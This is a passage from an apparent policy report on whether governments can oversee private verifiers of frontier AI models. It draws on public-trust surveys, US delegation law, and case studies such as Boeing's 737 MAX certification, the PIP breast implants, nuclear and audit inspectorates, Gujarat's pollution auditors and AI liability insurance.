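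GSDRC also reports that people tend to view their government more favourably when they can influence how a service works or complain about it. Researchers have found this in both rich and poor countries. If the same is true of AI, an agency might gain more public acceptance by hearing complaints and explaining its decisions than by running every test itself.

### A regulator is not a clinic

People may judge a regulator differently from a service provider. A patient knows whether she got her medicine and can credit whoever she thinks provided it. But most people don't notice when a regulator keeps a dangerous model off the market. They are more likely to hear of the regulator after it fails, when officials and private verifiers would be dividing the blame. The aid studies therefore can't show whether the public would credit a government for the unnoticed successes of verifiers it had licensed.

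A regulator also has to compel companies, which requires acceptance from developers as well as the public. The aid studies did not measure anything similar. The nearest evidence concerns public bodies that compel people, and it is mixed. Sacks found a favourable link for the tax department but none for the courts or police. Dietrich and colleagues warn that their results might not extend from health to security, where people see the state as central to keeping order. Stopping AI-assisted attacks on hospitals is closer to security than to health care, even though hospitals are the victims.

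### Whom do Americans want to check AI?

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults about AI. According to its report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the United States, 44% did and 47% did not. Republicans were more trusting (54%) than Democrats (36%). The president was a Republican, so some of that gap probably reflects opinions of him more than of any agency's competence. An AI agency that does good work could still lose the trust of many of one party's supporters after an election.

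Independent experts get more support when a survey offers them as an option. Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) found that 72% of US adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. Opinion was more divided on who should write the rules. The government was chosen by 54%, 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and 16% would let each company write its own. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so many may want both public and private rules.

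Gallup ran this survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China. The project's founder, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google and has invested in AI companies. These interests are a reason to examine the survey questions carefully, though a sponsor that favours rapid progress has no obvious motive to exaggerate support for outside testing.

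The larger problem is the phrase "independent experts", which could describe a scientist at CAISI, a researcher at METR, or an auditor whom Larkfield, the imaginary developer, pays and can replace next year. People who approve of the first two might object to the third. The survey is good evidence that Americans don't want developers to evaluate their own work, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a verifier chosen by the developer.

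### To whom does a private verifier answer?

A popular verifier could still lack normative legitimacy if the people affected cannot learn its reasons, challenge its decisions or remove it. By these standards, an evaluator invited by a developer is much less legitimate than a public agency, and a licensed verifier is somewhere in between.

| | Invited evaluator | Verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act | US federal agency |
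|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove it? | The developer, by ending its access | The licensing official; the developer can also hire another | The president can replace its leaders, and Congress can change its powers |
| Must it give reasons? | Only if its agreement requires them | Yes, in reports to the developer and the government | Yes, for most binding decisions |
| Can the public obtain its records? | Only what it publishes | A redacted report | On request, apart from secrets and other exemptions |
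| Who can challenge its findings? | Critics, in public | The Under Secretary, by ordering another assessment | Those directly affected can often go to court |

The public's access to a verifier's files could depend on whether officials ask for them. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a study of diabetes treatments that private researchers had carried out with federal money. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never used it. The US Supreme Court held that the data were therefore not government records, so the doctors could not demand them under the Freedom of Information Act. Similarly, the public would be unable to use the Act to get a verifier's files that an agency had a right to obtain but never requested.

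A right to appeal may also help developers more than the public. If a verifier refused to approve Larkfield's model, Larkfield would know at once and could afford lawyers. If the verifier wrongly approved the model and someone later used it in an attack on a hospital, the patients might not learn of the approval until after the attack.

Giving reasons matters most when a verifier has to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. If an agency reviewed the verifier's judgement and published its own reasons, voters would at least know which officials to hold responsible.

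### The legal limit on private power

American constitutional law limits how much federal power Congress can give to a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, because a public commission decided whether to approve them. Under these rulings, a private body may help an agency regulate only if it remains subordinate to the agency.

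The Supreme Court applied this rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, runs the fund day to day and forecasts how much money it will need. The FCC uses those forecasts to set the companies' contributions. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the arrangement gave government power to a private company.

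The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, described the company as an adviser and administrator working under the FCC, which appoints its board and approves its budget. The company cannot make policy, and anyone unhappy with a decision can appeal to the FCC. Its forecasts take effect only after the FCC approves them, although the FCC can do so by staying silent for 14 days.

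A licensed AI verifier would probably be safe under this rule if it only tested models and advised officials. Most of the verifiers' work under the FRONTIER Act fits that description, since the government would still handle enforcement. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be more vulnerable because they could write requirements and fine their clients, unless an agency could review the requirements and the fines.

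The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates brokerage firms, tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities from the industry. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the authority probably could not do so until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official had looked at the case. A developer could raise the same objection to a law that let a private verifier, acting alone, block a model's release.

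The rule keeps final authority with the government but doesn't ensure that officials have the expertise to use it well. In the FCC case, the lower court criticized the agency for approving the company's proposals with very little scrutiny, but the Supreme Court was satisfied that the FCC had the power to reject them. An Under Secretary with no engineers could have the same power over AI verifiers' findings and still let them all stand without understanding them.

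## What happened to regulators that delegated inspection?

In delegated inspection, a regulator has private bodies or the regulated company's own staff do checks that the law assigns to the regulator. In US aviation, this practice left officials with a poor understanding of the software behind two fatal crashes. In Europe, private inspectors missed a fraud in breast implants for years. US nuclear power did better with an industry inspectorate that worked alongside a government agency, which kept its own inspectors. US company auditing had almost no routine public inspection until a scandal in 2001 led Congress to create it.

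### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design, and each finished aircraft needs a certificate before it enters service. Manufacturers' employees, known as designees, have done some of this work for the FAA for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the arrangement changed after 2005. Engineers acting as designees used to deal regularly with an FAA contact. Under a new scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorised whole companies instead, and Boeing came to appoint and manage about 1,500 designees. Boeing managers and advisers stood between the designees and the FAA's specialists, which spared the specialists many routine questions but cut them off from people who knew about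 problems.

The FAA meant to delegate checks on familiar, low-risk designs and keep checks on anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for Boeing's 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's own employees did most of the checking on the 737 MAX, despite the large public role that Stein and colleagues found in aviation.

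The work that the FAA first kept and later handed over included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings made it repeatedly push the nose down on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

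Some designees had known of warning signs. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Four designees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a designee asked colleagues at Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, but did not raise this with the FAA. The rules often didn't require designees to pass on such concerns, and they had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

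The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, six of them senior, for all the company's airliners. An international panel of regulators concluded that these engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge whether the MAX met the rules, because they had been little involved in the work. This supports the worry that officials lose skill when other people run the tests, though the panel had no earlier measure of the engineers' skill for comparison. The committee blames the shortage of FAA staff for how much work went to Boeing, and state highway departments also delegated partly because they were understaffed.

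Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) reached a similar conclusion in 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

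Delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing and overruled agency specialists who understood the problem, for example over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions when the agency was recertifying the MAX after the crashes.

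### How the FAA took work back

Congress had encouraged delegation for years. A law passed in October 2018, the month of the first crash, directed the FAA to make full use of delegation. Elias (2021) reports in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress repealed that instruction in December 2020 and made it illegal to put undue pressure on designees. The new law also stopped the FAA from delegating approval of key safety features, though it kept the ODA scheme, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*.

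The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* lists what the agency did next. The agency began to approve or reject each new designee at companies that design aircraft, and set up a permanent office to oversee delegation. It also made more use of independent specialists, who look for features whose failure could be catastrophic. These changes bring officials closer to the technical work, but the list doesn't show how much more the officials now understand.

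In November 2019 the FAA also took over from Boeing the final inspection and certification of each new 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787. By August 2023 its inspectors had done more than 900 of these inspections, and some FAA managers asked to give the task back because they thought quality was improving. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that, in the managers' own data, inspectors were finding nearly three more problems per 737 in July 2023 than in December 2020. That increase is not evidence of improvement, though it may reflect either worse work by Boeing or inspectors getting better at finding faults.

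In January 2024, before senior officials approved the request, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. A photograph from Boeing's factory showed that bolts were missing from the plug in three places.

Over three years, the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing's 737 and 787 production, though its rules required only 54. But inspectors could choose what to examine, and some chose processes they already knew. They mostly worked weekday day shifts, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times. The FAA also had no complete record of which processes it had checked. It was slow to resolve complaints that Boeing had pressured designees. It had closed only 14 of 34, and those took an average of 335 days.

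Starting in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA 2025), which allowed an unusually direct comparison of public and delegated inspection. After eight months, the FAA reported "comparable production quality findings" from both, and returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026 (FAA 2026). That is encouraging, but the announcement included no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA would compare their results with its own. The comparison also covers only the last check on each aircraft, whereas the failure over MCAS happened when the FAA approved the design.

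Congress is again under pressure to speed up aircraft approvals. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) describe a bipartisan bill that would streamline approval of new types of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, and have the FAA issue guidance on delegating approval work.

### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

European law leaves most checks on riskier medical devices to notified bodies. These are organisations, mostly private, that national authorities designate to assess devices before manufacturers can sell them. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. Under the rules that applied from the 1990s, a breast implant could reach patients without approval from any public agency.

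Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, audited PIP's quality system for more than a decade. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French officials exposed the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

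France still had officials with the power to enter PIP's factory and the skill to recognise what they found there. The case doesn't prove that public inspectors are better at their jobs, because these officials knew what they were looking for and their agency had also missed the fraud for years. Ten years before the French inspection, the US Food and Drug Administration had also inspected the factory, looking at a different type of implant, and had warned the company about serious manufacturing faults.

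In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. A new EU regulation that year made unannounced visits compulsory. It also required notified bodies to apply for designation again, and experts from the European Commission and other countries helped assess them.

Around 80 notified bodies worked under the EU's old medical device rules in the early 2010s. Only about 20 had qualified under the new rules when they took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted more than 8,000 applications and received fewer than 2,000 certificates. The EU feared that hospitals would run out of devices, so in 2023 it let many old certificates remain valid until 2027 or 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

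European authorities became better at supervising notified bodies, but they did not build a public inspectorate that could assess devices in their place. When too few notified bodies qualified, the authorities had to choose between shortages and relying for longer on certificates issued under rules they considered too weak.

In the *BMJ* in 2016, Thomas Hwang and colleagues studied new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices, including some that never made the news. Of those approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States, where a public agency makes the decision. The gap may not come from private inspection, because the EU also demanded less clinical evidence.

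### Nuclear power's second inspectorate

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, gave up none of its legal duties and kept inspectors permanently stationed at the plants. INPO was therefore more an addition to public inspection than a case of delegation.

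INPO sends teams that include engineers from other utilities to each plant about every two years, and grades what they find. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this peer pressure worked because every utility believed that an accident at one plant could shut down the whole industry.

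Peer pressure had limits, as Rees showed with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO, the industry's own inspector, criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The utility responded only after the shutdown, when INPO pressed its board for changes and its top executives left.

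Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one a year in the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, and operators were gaining experience.

Public and private inspectors can miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only its thin inner lining. Neither the NRC's resident inspectors nor INPO's teams had caught the damage. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

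Critics also object to INPO's secrecy. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public interest group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence. Confidentiality may make utilities more candid, and it let the NRC learn things that INPO might otherwise not have shared, but it also meant that outsiders could not use the reports to judge either body.

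In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reorganise and to decide on reactor licences faster, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. If this leads utilities to doubt that the NRC would close a plant, they may also take INPO's criticism less seriously.

### From peer review to public inspection of auditors

American companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside auditor to check their accounts. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could punish an auditor after a scandal, but it did not routinely inspect audits.

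The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. Around the time of the collapse, Andersen passed a review by another big firm, Deloitte.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is legally a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year, and can fine or bar auditors. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, so it doesn't depend on annual appropriations from Congress, and it can pay higher salaries than a government agency. In effect, Congress used a private legal form to build public capacity that the SEC had lacked.

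Some evidence suggests that these inspections improve audits. Several countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to report weaknesses at their clients. Even so, 39% of the audits the PCAOB examined in 2024 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

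The PCAOB has also lost staff to the firms it inspects. Former employees who had moved to KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill, so the PCAOB survived. The SEC's new chairman then asked the PCAOB's chair to leave. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about 9% and appointed new leaders to the board in January 2026. Moving inspectors into the SEC need not weaken them if their pay, numbers and powers stay the same, but a smaller budget makes those harder to maintain.

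### Did inspectors and threats make the difference?

| | Who did the routine checking | What the regulator could still do | What broke or held | Was capacity rebuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Inspect factories, refuse approval, ground aircraft | The FAA misunderstood MCAS | Partly; Boeing again issues final certificates |
| EU medical devices | Notified bodies paid by manufacturers | Inspect after a warning, withdraw products | PIP's fraud lasted for years | Better supervision of notified bodies, but no public body to replace them |
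| US nuclear power | NRC inspectors, with INPO alongside | Inspect every plant and close it | Fewer emergency shutdowns, though both missed Davis-Besse | The NRC never gave up its inspectors |
| US company audits | Audit firms reviewing one another | Punish auditors after a scandal | Peer review missed Andersen's failures | Yes, through the PCAOB, now with a smaller budget |

Delegation may do the least damage where a regulator keeps its own inspectors and can credibly threaten companies. Nuclear power is the closest fit, since the NRC had both inspectors and a credible threat. The SEC before 2002 could threaten companies but had hardly any inspectors, so it usually acted after investors had lost their money. European authorities had some inspectors but used them mainly after something had gone wrong.

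Aviation is the hardest case for the proposition, because the FAA had inspectors in Boeing's factories and could ground its aircraft. But FAA engineers had little part in the riskiest design work, and the threat of penalties was weak in practice. Boeing paid $12 million under a settlement that took effect in 2016 and resolved 13 enforcement cases and investigations, and it risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a June 2019 press report that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties. So it seems to matter which work the inspectors do and whether the company expects the regulator to punish it.

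The choice of cases makes delegation look worse than it usually is. People study the 737 MAX, PIP and Enron because they were disasters, while correct approvals get little attention. In 2018, employees of four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, although better pilot training and air traffic control may have contributed as much as good certification. That record also excludes foreign airlines, so it would not have included either MAX crash.

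Nuclear power's better result may also be due as much to the industry as to the regulator. Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another, and each feared that another's accident would close its own plants. Boeing, by contrast, was competing with Airbus for orders, and the committee found that this pressure led Boeing to cut costs and protect the MAX's schedule. Keeping more FAA engineers on the design work might have exposed the danger of MCAS, but Boeing would still have had reasons to play that danger down.

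## Can a government supervise verifiers without their expertise?

A government can supervise verifiers with far fewer experts than it would need to test every model itself, but it still needs some. Judging a test usually takes less work than running it, and rules about who picks and pays the verifier can remove much of the temptation to cheat. Neither of these advantages helps the government much in deciding whether the verifier looked for the right dangers.

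In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that governments turn to private verifiers because their own agencies lack expertise, but then need a public body to remove the lenient ones. That body needs enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

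The dilemma is weaker if a small group of experts can supervise a large amount of testing. Ten excellent evaluators could not test every frontier model themselves, but they might be able to judge the tests that others run on all these models.

### Running a test and judging it

Stein and colleagues asked specialists how much work each part of auditing one AI model would take. Eleven specialists from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits replied. The table shows totals based on their estimates for the next one to three years, assuming the risks are severe. The first row covers only the four most demanding kinds of model test: attacks by outside experts, tests for behaviour such as deception, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society.

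| What the audit examines | Collecting the evidence (person-months) | Judging it (person-months) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities, behaviour and effects | 40 to 400 | 3 to 20 |
| The company's risk and quality management | About 1 to 7 | Up to 0.5 |
| The company's cybersecurity | 2 to 5 | 1 to 3 |

If developers release ten major models a year, running the four kinds of model test on all of them would take 33 to 333 full-time staff, while judging the results would take 3 to 17. The saving in staff is much smaller for cybersecurity. The estimates date from early 2024, and the specialists stressed that the figures were very uncertain, but the gap for model tests is so wide that it would remain even if the estimates were far off.

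The table measures time, though, not skill. Someone who judges an expert attack on a model needs about as much expertise as the people who carried it out. The difficulty of checking a verifier's work also depends on the result. If a verifier reports that Larkfield's model wrote a working attack on a hospital's network, an official can test the attack on a copy of the network. If the verifier reports that the model could not do it, the official has to work out what the verifier failed to try. CAISI's testers first judged the flaws in ChatGPT Agent useless to an attacker, and a reviewer could have caught the mistake only by thinking of the hijacking technique that the testers later added.

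Officials can easily check some things, such as results on a benchmark with fixed questions or whether a company follows its own written procedures. But certificates mostly cover claims that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards work, which are the hardest to check.

### Which checks should stay public?

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They scored each regime low, medium or high on seven factors, using rough proxies where they had no direct measure. For example, they used salaries to estimate how rare auditors' skills were, and the number of Google News results to estimate public attention.

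Four of the factors make up what they call criticality: how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and where a few companies dominated the market. From this pattern Stein and colleagues derived three steps for assigning a check:

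1. Decide whether the check is critical. If it is, give it to a public body or to an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. If it isn't, ask who already has the staff, skill and access, or could build them most cheaply. A large volume of routine checks favours private auditors.
3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies participate directly in tests that involve national security, sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine companies' governance and most of their security, and run standard benchmarks that need only an ordinary user's access. The FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of this testing, including the most sensitive, to private bodies.

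The reasoning assumes that industries have mostly ended up with arrangements that suit them. It also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Company accounts averaged 1.4 across all seven factors, on a scale from 1 to 3, and nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.7. Advanced AI averaged anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. Someone who thinks AI catastrophes are far-fetched could follow the same three steps and conclude that private auditors should do most of the work.

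### Hundreds of staff, or thousands?

Stein and colleagues also counted the public employees who work on audits in each American regime. They then scaled the numbers to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion, their figure for the United States in 2024.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Share who are technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 | 40–60% |
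| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of people if AI remains critical and a few companies continue to dominate it.

Aviation has about 29 public audit staff for every $1 billion of revenue. At that ratio, an industry with $25 billion in revenue would have roughly 720. American AI revenue is now several times larger than that, and the same ratio would give about 2,900 staff for $100 billion.

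That figure is too crude to plan with, as Stein and colleagues say of their own estimates. If twice as many people subscribe to the same model, revenue doubles but officials have no more models to test. A developer with hardly any sales might train a dangerous model. The method can go badly wrong, as in the nuclear row, where 40 people become more than 1,000 because nuclear cybersecurity brings in less than $1 billion a year. The row for company accounts is flawed for another reason, because it counts the two SEC officials who oversee the PCAOB but leaves out the PCAOB's own inspectors.

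The number of models is a better basis than revenue for estimating how many staff are needed. The specialists estimate that running and judging the most demanding tests on ten models a year would take between 36 and 350 people. A total also doesn't show where the people work. Aviation's total is 1,800, but only about 24 FAA engineers oversaw all of Boeing's airliners.

The study's evidence about timing comes from aviation, life sciences and nuclear cybersecurity, where public bodies learned from continuing access to companies' information. They used what they learned to write more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors could take over some of the work. In those industries, public expertise came before delegation and made it easier.

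### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Part of a supervisor's job is to catch verifiers who distort their findings to please a client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether different rules could make that work unnecessary. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the factory and the state's pollution board.

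The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

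Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
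- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more.

The colleges also took readings at some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

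Under the new rules, false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it.

The factories also became cleaner. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the difference at 28%. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because honest reports led factories to clean up only where they expected the board to act. The board threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of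 cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. Two years may have been too short for auditors and colleges to start colluding. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

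### From Gujarat to the rest of India

Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, using software that assigns auditors at random so that neither factories nor officials can choose them. Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) extended random assignment to registered environmental auditors throughout India. Under these rules, private audits only supplement government inspection, and an official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's. India therefore still needs officials who can inspect a factory. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique from Law and Other Things, warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the new auditors' credibility.

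A second experiment in Gujarat shows why officials' own knowledge still matters. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. When inspectors decided where to go, they visited half of the factories less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator's information was poor. So although choosing auditors at random helps prevent favouritism, choosing which factories to inspect at random wastes inspections.

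### Credit ratings before 2008

Weil compares AI verifiers to credit-rating agencies, the firms that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Regulators in many countries rely on their ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities usually chose and paid the agency that rated them, and could look for the one that would give the best rating.

A lack of expertise does not fully explain the agencies' inaccurate ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged securities built from bundles of debt more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid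 agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Reformers left this arrangement largely in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree that issuers would pay up front for ratings, and Congress later limited what else the agencies could sell to the companies they rated, but issuers still chose and paid the agencies. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Supervisors therefore had to look for bias that different rules on who chooses and pays the agencies might have prevented. The SEC has only about 30 people to examine and register rating agencies, and few of them are technical specialists.

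### Making insurers do the checking

Weil would keep private verifiers but make them pay for their mistakes. His plan would hold developers liable for the harm they cause and require them to insure against it. An insurer that wrongly judged Larkfield safe would lose money on claims, so it would have a reason to hire good evaluators, keep monitoring the company, and demand repairs as a condition of cover.

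Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the tests remain honest because customers don't want products that could hurt them. A cyberattack by an AI model would mostly hurt people who had never bought the model, so customers would put less pressure on its developer.

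Weil argues that this plan needs less public expertise than licensing verifiers does. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay claims and are following ordinary conduct rules, and neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. He is right about routine supervision, but officials can't choose between $1 billion and $50 billion of minimum cover without some idea of how much damage a model could do.

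The plan also has a limit that Weil acknowledges. Suppose that Larkfield's insurer has $5 billion and that Larkfield's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage:

expected damage to society = $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million a year

expected loss to the insurer = $5 billion ÷ 10,000 = $500,000 a year

The insurer goes bankrupt at $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about losses beyond that, and its premium would reflect one two-hundredth of the danger. For such risks, Weil says, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep "targeted public oversight" of whatever the premium doesn't cover. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and having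 the government cover part of the largest losses.

Weil's plan therefore still needs public experts for catastrophes, which are the reason for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, so it still faces the dilemma he raised. He replies that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment of AI agents, also make catastrophes less likely. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, because it was an insurable loss that exposed the kind of failure people fear on a larger scale. The argument works less well for biological weapons, because an insurer would learn very little from years without a claim.

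Insurers may not want the job either. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, state insurance commissioners have reportedly approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from companies' policies. But Weil points out that some insurers already cover chatbot errors, and that the industry insured satellites and nuclear reactors before it had loss records for them. A law requiring insurance would create demand for it but wouldn't oblige insurers to offer it.

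Cyber insurance is the closest test so far, and observers disagree about what it shows. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits worried insurers with helping to make precautions such as multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw the opposite lesson and doubt that liability is the best route to safety.

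### How much expertise could cheap checks save?

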